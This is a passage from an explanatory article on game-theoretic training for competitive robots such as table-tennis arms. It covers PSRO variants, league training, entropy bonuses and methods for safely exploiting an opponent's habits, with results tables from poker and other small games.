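| Round | Robot's policies | Opponent's policies | Robot's mix | New policy | Robot's exploitability |
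|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Lean left | Always left | Robot aims right | 0.25 |
| 2 | Left, right | Lean left | Always right | Opponent leans right | 0.15 |
| 3 | Left, right | Lean left, lean right | Left 37.5 percent | None | 0 |

Reinforcement learning only finds good replies, which can be deterministic. The program calculates the proportions, including the 37.5 percent, from the payoff table, so the robot never has to learn them by trial and error.

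Lanctot and colleagues point out that several older methods fit the same scheme and differ only in how they weight the finished policies that a new policy trains against. Putting all the weight on the most recent one gives a chain of best responses, the method that cycled above. Weighting them all equally gives fictitious play, and using equilibrium weights gives the double oracle algorithm of 2003, which PSRO extends to games too large for exact best responses.

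The standard PSRO program that Rudolph and colleagues used plays 1,000 games by default to fill in each entry of the table, so 20 policies on each side would require 400,000 games. A simulator can play that many, but a physical robot hardly could.

PSRO's final strategy picks one policy at the start of each game and uses it throughout. A robot that treats each point as a game draws again for every point, but if the game is a whole match, an opponent might recognise the policy after a few shots and prepare for it. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) notes that, in the worst case, mixing only at the start can be exponentially less efficient than mixing during play.

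### When the population has to be very large

PSRO guarantees an equilibrium only if it runs to the end, which takes too much computation in large games. If it stops early, its latest mix of strategies may be worse than an earlier one. McAleer and colleagues illustrate this with a game of three strategies, in which the second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. When each player has only the first strategy, exploitability is 1. Once both players have added the second, the equilibrium of their payoff table is to play it every time, because the table does not yet include the third. Exploitability then rises to 2.

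The least exploitable mix of the same two strategies, playing the first two thirds of the time and the second one third, would have reduced exploitability to 2/3. McAleer and colleagues developed a variant, *Anytime PSRO*, that looks for this least exploitable mix. It keeps training an opponent against the current mix while shifting the mix towards whichever policies do best against that opponent. With exact best responses and enough updates, exploitability can rise by only a small amount, if at all, from one round to the next.

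This makes it safer to stop early, but the population can still need many policies. In rock-paper-scissors, it needs all three moves before a mix of them can be an equilibrium. McAleer and colleagues tested a version with 50 moves, where the equilibrium strategy plays each move equally often. A method that adds one deterministic policy at a time has to add all 50 to reach it.

Even a game with a simple equilibrium can require a very large population. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) considered rules that choose the training mix using only results between policies already in the population. For any such rule, they could construct a game with $N$ strategies on which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses just one strategy, which a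 rule with full knowledge of the game would find after at most three additions, even if $N$ were 100. These games are designed to be difficult, so the theorem does not show that table tennis would be this hard. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that in many games the number of strategies in the equilibrium mix shrinks as games get longer, depending on how much hidden information is revealed.

### Adding a policy that already mixes

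In the game with 50 moves, one stochastic policy that played every move equally often would finish the job at once. In general, the best policy to add would be the equilibrium strategy itself, but finding it is the original problem. McAleer and colleagues therefore add a rough approximation of it. In each round of their method, *Self-Play PSRO*, three things happen together:

1. An opponent practises against the current mix, which includes a new, unfinished strategy.
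2. The new strategy practises against that opponent.
3. The mix shifts towards the policies that do best against the opponent.

As the mix changes, the opponent's best reply changes too, so the new strategy has to keep adapting. At the end of the round, the program adds the new strategy's average behaviour over the round to the population, along with an ordinary best response. This average is stochastic, much as averaging over a cycle of rock, paper and scissors gives a random mix of the three. Training the new strategy takes more computing but no extra games, because it learns from games that the other policies play anyway.

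In the first few rounds of training, the method produced much less exploitable strategies than ordinary PSRO in the game with 50 moves and in small versions of poker, Liar's Dice and Battleship. In a game of rock-paper-scissors played four times in a row, the final mix after five rounds of training consisted mostly of the averaged strategies.

*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, includes an experiment that helps to explain the gain. When the researchers kept the mix fixed during each round, the opponent settled on one reply and the new strategy on one answer to it. The new strategy's average was then another deterministic policy, and the results were much worse.

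Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO because the mix is harder to adjust while one of its policies is still changing. McAleer and colleagues suggest switching methods partway through, but have no principled rule for when to switch. They also measured exploitability only in games that are tiny compared with robot sports, such as a poker game with 9,457 states.

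### Leagues and exploiters

The best-known use of a population is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that in 2019 reached Grandmaster level, the top rank of human players, in the video game StarCraft II. Players build armies while seeing only part of the map. Many strategies counter one another in a cycle, so a program that trained only against its latest version could lose the ability to beat an old strategy.

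AlphaStar's designers trained a league of agents with different roles. The main agents, meant to become the strongest players, practised against themselves and past members of the league, with more games against the ones they found hard to beat. Main exploiters practised only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters practised against the whole league to find weaknesses that all its members shared. From time to time, the program saved a copy of each agent as a permanent opponent.

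An exploiter needs only to find weaknesses in its opponents, not to play well in general. The adversarial policies that beat KataGo and the simulated robots did the same, but an exploiter does it during training, while the main agent can still learn from its losses. McAleer and colleagues describe AlphaStar's league training as somewhat similar to PSRO with elements of self-play. Unlike PSRO, the league trains its main agents continuously instead of starting a new policy in each round, and AlphaStar's designers chose the proportions of different opponents themselves.

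### A population as a defence

Gleave and colleagues found that retraining a simulated robot against one adversary left it vulnerable to the next. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that the robot had seen too few kinds of adversary. They trained a policy, the protagonist, against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between improving each opponent against a frozen protagonist and improving the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. They then froze the protagonist permanently and trained new adversaries to beat it.

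The experiments used two simple games rather than the simulated robots. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. In Simple Push, the defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's behaviour. Each protagonist trained for 25 million time steps and each adversary for up to 50 million.

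In Laser Tag, adversaries learned to outscore ordinary self-play policies after fewer than 15 million steps on average, though some policies took much longer to beat than others. Adversaries needed more steps on average against policies trained with 20 to 80 opponents, and usually more as the population grew. The results varied a lot between runs.

In Simple Push, an adversary playing as the defender scored almost twice as much against a self-play aggressor as the self-play defender did. Czempin and Gleave think the adversary may have misled the aggressor about the target by how it moved. After the aggressor trained with a population of opponents, adversaries no longer outscored the self-play defender, and two opponents worked about as well as any larger number. The attack worked in this game only after the researchers gave the players a channel for sending each other meaningless signals,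 so the aggressor may mainly have learned to ignore distractions.

Training against $n$ opponents takes $n+1$ times as many steps in total, so a population of 80 increases training from 25 million steps to about 2 billion. The self-play policies did not get this extra training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from variety. In Laser Tag, the measured benefit was a delay, since an opponent with enough practice could still find a winning policy. This matters if the protagonist stays frozen for months.

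### Two robots at one table

In 2022, Google DeepMind began a project in which two robot arms learn table tennis by playing each other. Pannag Sanketi of DeepMind and Heni Ben Amor of Arizona State University described it in IEEE Spectrum in July 2025, and Popular Science summarised their account in *Google set up two robotic arms for a game of infinite table tennis*.

At first, the arms cooperated to keep the ball in play and, after some adjustment by the engineers, learned to sustain long rallies. When the researchers changed the goal to winning points, progress stalled. The arms picked up new tactics but forgot some of what they had learned, and most rallies were short, often ending when one arm hit a ball the other could not return.

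Part of this resembles the cycling in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that learns to beat the latest opponent forgets how to beat an older one. Separately, when most points end after a stroke or two, neither robot gets much practice at later shots, including those that might have returned the winning stroke. Training against stored old opponents would help with the forgetting but might do little about the short rallies.

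Playing people helped with both. Human players of different levels kept the ball in play longer and exposed the robots to a wider range of shots and styles, and the robots became more consistent and less predictable. The human players therefore served much the same purpose as a population of training opponents, though they also brought skills that neither robot had. D'Ambrosio and colleagues' robot, which came from this project, went through repeated rounds of human play and retraining for the same reason. The two arms have since gone back to playing each other, and the researchers say the arms are still improving. However, Popular Science gives no figures that would separate the effect of varied opponents from that of extra practice.

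### Does a more varied population lose less?

If old and specialised opponents help, it seems natural to reward each new policy for being different from the rest. PSRO's best responses may resemble policies that the population already has, and an opponent from outside could exploit whatever they all neglect. Many variants of PSRO therefore add a diversity bonus and train each new policy $\pi$ to maximise

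$$U(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\,D(\pi,\Pi),$$

where $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is its expected result against the current mix $\sigma$, $D(\pi,\Pi)$ measures how much it differs from the population $\Pi$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus.

To judge whether this works, one needs a measure of the population as a whole. Zhang and colleagues use population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mix of the policies can achieve:

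$$\mathrm{PE}(\Pi)=\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(\Pi)}\mathrm{expl}(\sigma).$$

Here $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of all such mixes. A population of rock and paper has a population exploitability of 1/3, because its best mix plays paper two thirds of the time and still loses 1/3 per game to either paper or scissors. Adding scissors reduces this to zero. Suppose the rules also allow a fourth gesture that loses to all the others. Judged by the actions alone, it is as different from rock and paper as scissors is, but adding it instead of scissors leaves population exploitability at 1/3.

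Adding a policy can never raise this figure, because the mix can give it zero probability, so useless variety only wastes computing. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023), Yao and colleagues proved that a population can score higher on several earlier diversity measures without coming any closer to an equilibrium. They proposed a measure designed to avoid this and built it into a variant called PSD-PSRO. McAleer and colleagues also objected in 2022 that the best responses in such methods are still deterministic, so the population would still need to include every move in a game like the one with 50 moves.

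Zhang and colleagues put PSD-PSRO to the test in 2026, giving every method the same number of simulated game steps. Their largest game was a 13-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards at the same time to win prizes. The table shows population exploitability early and late in training, with and without the diversity bonus, for four ways of choosing the training mix:

| Training mix | Plain, 19 million steps | With diversity | Plain, 154 million steps | With diversity |
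|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the payoff table | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| AlphaRank | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The diversity bonus worsened results in all four cases early on. By the end, it had clearly helped in two, made little difference in a third and slightly hurt the version that uses the equilibrium. Perhaps favouring different policies reduces strength at first, then helps once the mix has enough good policies to combine. With only four runs per method, though, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

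Zhang and colleagues' method, Global PSRO, did much better than any of these, with 0.31 early on and 0.05 at the end. It trains a batch of candidate policies, each against a different mix of the existing population. It then estimates the population exploitability after adding each candidate and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with a best response to the resulting mix. To save computing, a single network represents all the candidates and takes the mix as part of its input.

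The batch contains varied policies, and the method checks whether a new policy is useful before keeping it. Much of the gain disappeared when the researchers skipped this check and picked a candidate from the same batch at random, and also when they removed the variety by including only the usual best response in the batch.

Adding a diversity bonus when training the candidates further improved Global PSRO overall. The gain was largest in Leduc Poker, a very small poker game, and small or inconsistent elsewhere. A bonus seems more useful for generating candidate policies than for deciding which ones to keep.

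### Robust partners and sabotage

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studies similar questions, mostly in cooperative games. In these games, an adversary rewarded for lowering its partner's score can refuse to cooperate. No partner could do well with it, so the partner learns nothing useful. Diversity methods that search for teams who play well together but badly with others can fail in the same way. In a simulated kitchen, agents trained by two such methods stood in front of the plates to block unfamiliar partners.

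Rational policy gradient rules this out by requiring every adversary to play a best response to some possible partner. Each adversary trains to score well with a helper called a manipulator, which learns to steer it towards behaviour that exposes the victim's weaknesses. In one test, a victim trained by self-play scored 240 with its usual partner but only 4.6 with an adversary found by this method. Self-play had produced a policy that relied on both cooks going clockwise round the kitchen, and the adversary went the other way.

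A coin-collecting game allows a direct comparison of diversity with training against adversaries. The figures are the victim's average reward during training and under an attack that looks for partners with whom another agent does well but the victim does badly:

| Victim's training | Reward in training | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Diversity, with the new method | 0.98 | 0.25 |
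| Training against an adversary, with the new method | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Training on regret, with the new method | 0.93 | 0.84 |

"Training on regret" means practising with partners chosen for the gap between the learner's score and a second agent's. In this game, diversity gave little more protection than self-play, while the two methods that searched for the learner's weaknesses gave a lot of protection. Diversity was more useful in the simulated kitchen, where agents trained for diversity worked well with many partners they had not trained with.

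This work is only indirectly relevant to table tennis. In a zero-sum game like table tennis, an adversary has no reason to sabotage itself, so Lauffer and colleagues' version of adversarial training is identical to the ordinary kind. But their results suggest that playing with many partners and being hard to exploit are separate abilities, and that training for the first may do little for the second.

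### Self-play with a stronger entropy bonus

All these methods are based on the assumption that self-play needs a population to keep it from cycling through the same strategies. Rudolph and colleagues questioned this, arguing that ordinary policy-gradient methods had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had tuned them poorly, particularly by using too small an entropy bonus.

The mathematics of rock-paper-scissors shows why the bonus could help. With weight $\alpha$, it raises the effective score of each move from $q_i$ to $q_i-\alpha\ln p_i$, which favours rarely played moves. If the probabilities now grow according to how far these scores exceed their average, the product that stayed constant before changes at the rate

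$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(p_R\,p_P\,p_S)=-\alpha\ln(p_R\,p_P\,p_S)-3\alpha H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the agent's choice in natural logarithms. The right-hand side is positive unless all three moves are equally likely. The product therefore keeps rising, and the agent spirals in to the equilibrium instead of circling it. In this game, the equilibrium is also the most random strategy. In other games, a fixed bonus pulls the agent somewhat past the right proportions.

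Magnetic mirror descent, or MMD, is a policy-gradient method built on this idea. At each step, it chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)}{\eta}-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The first term is the expected result, and the second keeps the new policy $\pi$ close to the current one, $\pi_t$. The last term pulls $\pi$ towards a reference policy $\rho$. If $\rho$ plays every action equally often, the last term works much like an entropy bonus. Rudolph and colleagues observed that parts of PPO serve the same three purposes.

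They compared MMD, PPO and a related method, PPG, with four more specialised methods, including NFSP, a neural-network version of fictitious play, and the original PSRO. The five games were Liar's Dice and two hidden-move versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. They trained 5,250 policies to find good settings and another 1,750 to evaluate the best settings. They trained each policy for 10 million steps and calculated its exploitability exactly.

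None of the specialised methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods, which were about equally good. NFSP came close in some cases, while PSRO did poorly in most. The table gives Rudolph and colleagues' average scores for MMD in direct matches, where 1 would mean winning every game and 0 an even contest, together with PSRO's exploitability over 50 different settings:

| Game | MMD against NFSP | MMD against PSRO | PSRO's exploitability, best tenth of settings | PSRO's exploitability, median |
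|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Dark Hex | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.72 or less | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.75 or less | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.79 or less | 0.99 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.80 or less | 0.99 |

By comparison, MMD reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. On average, the policy-gradient methods did best with entropy weights between 0.05 and 0.2. Defaults in popular software are usually between 0 and 0.01, so a researcher who kept them could easily have concluded that self-play does not work.

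PSRO occasionally found an exact equilibrium in only one of the five games, Dark Hex. It is also the only one in which the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so adding one good policy to the population is enough. This fits the idea that PSRO's main difficulty is collecting enough deterministic policies to mix.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison has limits. Four of the five games are much alike. Ten million steps may be too few for a method that trains a new policy from scratch in each round, and exploitability was still falling for every method in preliminary longer runs. They also tested only the original PSRO, not Self-Play PSRO or other later variants. Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO only with other forms of PSRO, not with self-play using a large entropy bonus. Testing the best methods of each kind against each other would be more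 informative than either comparison, especially in a game with continuous movement.

The policy-gradient approach is practical for a robot because it produces one stochastic network that can draw a new choice at every stroke, with no store of policies and no payoff table. In a match, the robot must draw from the network's probabilities. If it always played its most likely choice instead, as Dong and colleagues' humanoid did, a robot that had learned to aim left 37.5 percent of the time would aim right every time, and its exploitability in the aiming game would rise from zero back to 0.15.

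## How much to randomise, and what it costs

A robot that randomises scores fewer points against a weak opponent but is harder for a strong one to exploit. How much it should randomise depends on how likely the opponent is to notice a habit and how much they could gain by countering it.

### The price of a favourite shot

In the aim-and-lean game, the equilibrium mix wins 0.55 of points against anyone, and always aiming left wins 0.60 against an opponent who leans left only 40 percent of the time. Suppose the robot blends the two. Before each shot, it commits to aiming left with probability $w$, and otherwise draws from the equilibrium mix. It then wins

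$$0.60w+0.55(1-w)=0.55+0.05w$$

against the opponent with the habit, and

$$0.30w+0.55(1-w)=0.55-0.25w$$

against one who has noticed and always leans left. If the opponent counters on a fraction $f$ of points and keeps to the habit on the rest, the average is

$$0.55+w\,(0.05-0.30f).$$

The bracket is positive only if $f$ is below one sixth, so always aiming left is worthwhile only if the opponent counters it on fewer than one point in six.

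The break-even point is the same for every $w$. If $f$ were known, no blend could beat the better of always aiming left and playing the equilibrium mix. Blending is useful when $f$ is unknown because it caps the loss at $0.25w$. If a loss of up to 0.05 per point is acceptable, the robot can set $w=0.2$, which makes it aim left exactly half the time. The coin toss is therefore a cautious bet on the opponent's habit, with a win rate of 0.56 if the habit continues and 0.50 if the opponent counters.

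A mild preference can also gain more in total, because it takes longer to notice. The equilibrium mix produces four lefts in a row only 2 percent of the time, so an opponent might suspect an always-left robot after four shots. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the coin toss, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the opponent needs about 95 shots. By then the coin toss has gained about one point over the equilibrium mix, compared with a fifth of a point for four shots to the left. An opponent who counters every time would need 19 shots to win back the coin toss's gain and one shot to win back the always-left robot's.

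### Setting a floor under the reward

These calculations require a table of results. *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) covers cases where the designer has no such table. In one example, a drone patrols a disaster area while unknown attackers study its route. The planner doesn't know what the attackers want or what they could do, so it makes the drone as unpredictable as it can while keeping the patrol effective.

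The planner needs a Markov decision process that describes the patrol, a minimum expected reward $E_{\min}$, and a very random reference policy, such as one that picks every action equally often. Ideally it would find the policy with the highest entropy among those that earn at least $E_{\min}$. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the drone takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, but the entropy is neither convex nor concave in them, so a solver may be slow or stop at a poor solution.

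Paruchuri and colleagues therefore offered two faster methods. One finds the policy $x^*$ with the highest reward, $E^*$, and blends it with the reference policy $\bar x$, which earns $\bar E$:

$$x=(1-\beta)\,x^*+\beta\,\bar x,\qquad \beta=\frac{E^*-E_{\min}}{E^*-\bar E}.$$

This earns exactly $E_{\min}$. The other method requires the drone, in every state, to choose each action at least $\beta$ times as often as the reference policy does. It finds the highest reward possible under that rule, then adjusts $\beta$ until the reward is close to $E_{\min}$. In one example, this second method gave the following results, from which the last column follows by division:

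| $\beta$ | Expected reward | Entropy | Reward lost per extra unit of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28.57 | 4.24 | – |
| 0.4 | 25.57 | 6.82 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 22.84 | 8.69 | 1.46 |
| 0.8 | 20.57 | 9.88 | 1.91 |

Each further unit of unpredictability reduced the drone's reward by more than the last. Across ten simulated patrols, the drone could reach the maximum entropy if it accepted about half of the best possible reward. Maximising entropy directly gained only about 10 percent more entropy than the second method and took about seven times as long.

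The guarantee covers the patrol's reward but not the damage an attacker might do. Paruchuri and colleagues measured security by the number of yes-or-no questions an attacker who knows the policy would need to ask to identify the drone's actions. At an entropy of 8, the attacker needed about nine. This measure is sensible when nothing else is known, but it can be misleading in a contest with known payoffs, as it is for the coin toss in the aiming game.

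Security planners also choose their method according to what they know about the adversary. *Security via Strategic Randomization*, from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes using the 2006 algorithms to plan patrols when there is no information about the adversary, and a different approach when there is some. *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2007) studies defenders who commit to a mixed strategy that adversaries observe before choosing their own. In that setting, the defender can maximise its own reward instead of using entropy as a substitute. Table tennis belongs with these better-informed cases, because we know the opponent is trying to win the point.

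### What an entropy bonus insures against

An entropy bonus puts a price on entropy instead of a floor under the reward. Eysenbach and Levine showed in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) that maximising reward plus this bonus also prepares a policy for certain worst cases. For a single choice among finitely many actions, the key step is the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\alpha H(\pi)=\min_{\Delta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta]+\alpha\ln\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}\Big\}.$$

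On the right-hand side, an imaginary adversary subtracts an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the reward for each action, and the last term penalises these subtractions. The adversary's best choice is $\Delta(a)=\alpha\ln\pi(a)$ plus any constant, so it reduces the reward most for the actions that the policy uses most. The adversary resembles an opponent who has learned which shot the policy plays most often.

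The resemblance is limited. Suppose the robot trains with an entropy bonus against the opponent who leans left 40 percent of the time. Aiming left beats aiming right by 0.08, so by the same formula as for the forehand and backhand, the best policy at $\alpha=0.1$ aims left 69 percent of the time and has an exploitability of 0.13. Raising $\alpha$ moves the probability of aiming left closer to 50 percent but never below it, and the equilibrium probability is 37.5 percent. As long as the practice opponent keeps its habit, no entropy bonus can bring the exploitability below 0.05.

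The identity still holds in this game, but its imaginary adversary does not match the real opponent. The imaginary adversary can change the reward for each action separately, subject to a penalty term that depends on $\alpha$. The real opponent can only change how often they lean each way, which always lowers the reward for one shot and raises it for the other, and they face no such penalty term.

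*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* also covers changes in how the environment responds to actions, under stricter conditions. The proof's objective uses the logarithm of the reward, so every reward must be positive, and a reward of minus 1 for a lost point would have to be changed. The objective also includes the unpredictability of both the action and the next state, so the ordinary bonus, which covers only the action, does not meet the conditions. The low exploitability that Rudolph and colleagues measured with large bonuses came from self-play, where the opponent's replies change the rewards during training.

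### Hedging a forecast

Suppose the robot has a forecast of its opponent's strategy, perhaps from watching earlier matches, but does not fully trust it. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) models this doubt with a modified game in which the opponent must follow the forecast with probability $p$ and otherwise plays freely. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. At $p=0$ it is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the forecast.

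In the aiming game, the forecast is that the opponent leans left 40 percent of the time. An opponent who follows the forecast with probability $p$ and is otherwise free can lean left at most $0.4p+(1-p)=1-0.6p$ of the time. As long as this limit is at least one half, the opponent can still lean left at the equilibrium frequency, and the robot's answer is the equilibrium mix. Above $p=5/6$, the opponent cannot lean left often enough, so the robot always aims left. At that threshold the opponent is free on one point in six, the same break-even point as before. Poker involves many decisions, which allow far more gradual compromises.

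Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response wins at least as much against the forecast as any strategy that is no more exploitable. Let its exploitability be $\varepsilon$. The free part of the opponent holds the player to the value of the game minus $\varepsilon$. Another strategy with exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$ does at least that well against the same free part. If it also did better against the forecast, it would do better against the combination of the two, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response is already a best response to that combination.

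They tested the idea in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, using a simplified version of the game with about 6.5 billion states for the calculations. They built counter-strategies to seven poker programs, usually from five million observed hands. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750:

| Target program | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Near-equilibrium against target | Best response, average of eight opponents | Restricted response, average of eight |
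|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −11 | 58 |

The best responses won heavily against their targets and lost to most other programs. The restricted responses, with $p$ chosen to keep exploitability near 100, won less from their targets but rarely lost much to anyone. But the near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same eight opponents, a higher average than two of the four restricted responses shown here. Hedging helps most when the player has some idea of whom it is facing.

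A slightly outdated forecast of an opponent's play can still be useful. The programs S1239 and S1399 differed only in how long their equilibrium calculation had run, and the restricted response to S1239 won 106 against S1399, compared with 112 for the response built for S1399. This is encouraging for anyone preparing to play a robot whose designers retrain it between matches, if each retraining changes it as little.

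*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses the hedge during live play. Its agent starts from an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's choices. It treats a choice as a habit only when the whole confidence interval for its frequency lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, and it then assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. It computes restricted responses at several values of $p$. Before playing a response, it calculates the response's exact exploitability and rejects it if that exceeds a set limit. A wrong forecast can therefore make the agent miss potential winnings, but cannot push its expected loss beyond the limit.

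Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc poker, the agent eventually gained 6.2 times as much per hand as a method that waited until it had enough evidence to commit fully. With the same forecast and the same $p$, blending the equilibrium strategy with a best response gave an exploitability of 2.04, far above the budget of 0.15. Cutting the weight on the best response to a fourteenth would have met the budget, but it would also have cut the gain to a fourteenth. In one test, a restricted response at $p=0.5$ kept 46 percent of the best response's gain with 6 percent of its exploitability.

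The exact check is possible because these games are small. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches also ended before the agent could confirm many of its opponent's habits. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, writes that opponent modelling has so far had "quite limited" effectiveness in such games. A robot at a real table has fewer points to learn from than most poker programs, and it cannot calculate its worst case exactly.

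### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm found that a player can exploit an opponent without risking an average result below the value of the game, provided the opponent gives gifts. An opponent gives a gift by playing a strategy against which one of the player's equilibrium strategies earns more than the value of the game. The player can then risk that surplus to exploit the opponent. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains and extends this result.

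The aim-and-lean game has no gifts, because the equilibrium mix wins 0.55 whichever way the opponent leans. A robot there cannot exploit the 40 percent habit without some risk. Wang and colleagues' serve-returning robot, however, could receive gifts. Its safe mix of stances would return about 70 percent of serves to the middle and 46 percent of serves to either side, so every serve to the middle is a gift of about 0.24 of a return.

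The algorithms keep an account, $k$, which starts at zero. After each round,

$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\sigma_t,\tau_t)-v,$$

where $v$ is the value of the game, $\sigma_t$ is the player's strategy and $u$ is its expected result. To be cautious about what it could not observe, the player assumes that the opponent used $\tau_t$, the most damaging strategy consistent with what it saw. Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms spend the account in different ways:

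- One always plays the best reply to its forecast among strategies with exploitability of at most $k$.
- One plays an equilibrium strategy until $k$ covers the exploitability of a full best response.
- One saves its full exploitation for the end of the match.

In the serving example, always taking the forehand stance has an exploitability of 0.40, because it returns only 6 percent of serves to the left. Two serves to the middle would raise the account enough to allow the robot to use that stance once. If the next serve went to the left, the account would fall to 0.08 and the robot would return to the safe mix. Because the account never drops below zero, the robot's expected total over a match of any fixed length is at least $v$ per round.

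This requires starting from an exact equilibrium strategy, which is rarely available in large games. Jeary and Turrini replaced $v$ with the worst-case result of the player's starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) likewise proposes that adapting to an opponent should not make a strategy more exploitable than it already was. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a fixed worst-case limit even to exploratory play meant to find out how the opponent behaves.

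Jeary and Turrini tested their versions in a six-card form of Kuhn poker, a tiny betting game, over matches of 1,000 hands. The table shows average winnings in pounds per hand, where the first bet is £1 and the player's position is at a slight disadvantage:

| Opponent | Fixed near-equilibrium strategy | Waits until it can afford a best response | Risks whatever is in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
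| Random | 0.141 | 0.202 | 0.270 |
| Random for 100 hands, then a best response | −0.041 | −0.040 | −0.035 |
| Near equilibrium, with errors | −0.038 | −0.037 | −0.036 |
| Near equilibrium | −0.061 | −0.061 | −0.061 |

Safe exploitation nearly doubled the winnings from a random opponent, and still came out slightly ahead when that opponent switched to the best possible counter-strategy. It gained almost nothing against competent opponents. A professional table tennis player probably makes few mistakes that can be exploited safely, so a robot would have to accept some risk to profit from a professional's habits. Wang and colleagues' robot did this by guarding only against statistically plausible servers.

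### Where the protection fails

A robot can waste randomness on bad shots, for example when an entropy bonus rewards it for playing weak strokes. If the aiming game had a third shot that won with probability 0.30 whatever the opponent did, each tenth of its shots that the robot moved from the equilibrium mix to this one would lower its chance of winning a point by 0.025 against any opponent. Adding the shot could not make the equilibrium mix any safer.

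Poker programs have a related problem, because an equilibrium calculated for a simplified game may give some probability to actions that are poor in the full game. *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, by Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, describes two ways to adjust such a strategy before playing it. Thresholding removes actions whose probability is below a cut-off, and purification always plays the most probable action. Both can improve an approximate strategy, but removing only the rarest actions is safer when the game requires mixing.

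The right proportions also fail if the draws depend on one another. A designer who wanted exactly 37.5 percent of shots to go left might shuffle three lefts and five rights, play all eight, and shuffle again. An opponent who kept count would always know the eighth shot. By leaning towards whichever side had become too likely, that opponent could hold the robot to an average of about 0.48 over the block instead of 0.55. Drawing each shot independently avoids this.

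Even an independent draw loses its value if the robot's body gives it away in time. Suppose the opponent can read the direction on a fraction $c$ of shots and lean correctly. The equilibrium mix then wins 0.30 on the left shots that the opponent reads and 0.40 on the right ones, or 0.3625 on average, so its overall result is

$$0.55-0.1875c.$$

If the opponent reads one shot in five, the robot loses nearly four more points in a hundred. Changing the proportions does not help until $c$ passes 0.8. Above that, the robot does better by always aiming right, which wins 0.40 of the points even when the opponent expects it. Hiding the swing for longer, or choosing the target later, can therefore help more than calculating the probabilities more precisely.

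Randomising cannot fix a weakness that all the robot's strokes share, because the result of a mixture is an average of the results of its strokes. Takenaka's plain serve to Ace may have exposed such a weakness. If only some strokes have the weakness, randomising can help, but choosing a stroke without it would help more.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) studies two four-legged robots racing from opposite ends of a small field to reach each other's line. Entering a failure state counts as an immediate loss, so exploitability includes an opponent's ability to force such failures. To prevent them, the method combines reinforcement learning with a safety filter, a controller that overrides dangerous actions. A robot that avoids being forced into a failure can become less exploitable without becoming harder to predict.

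### When others need to know what comes next

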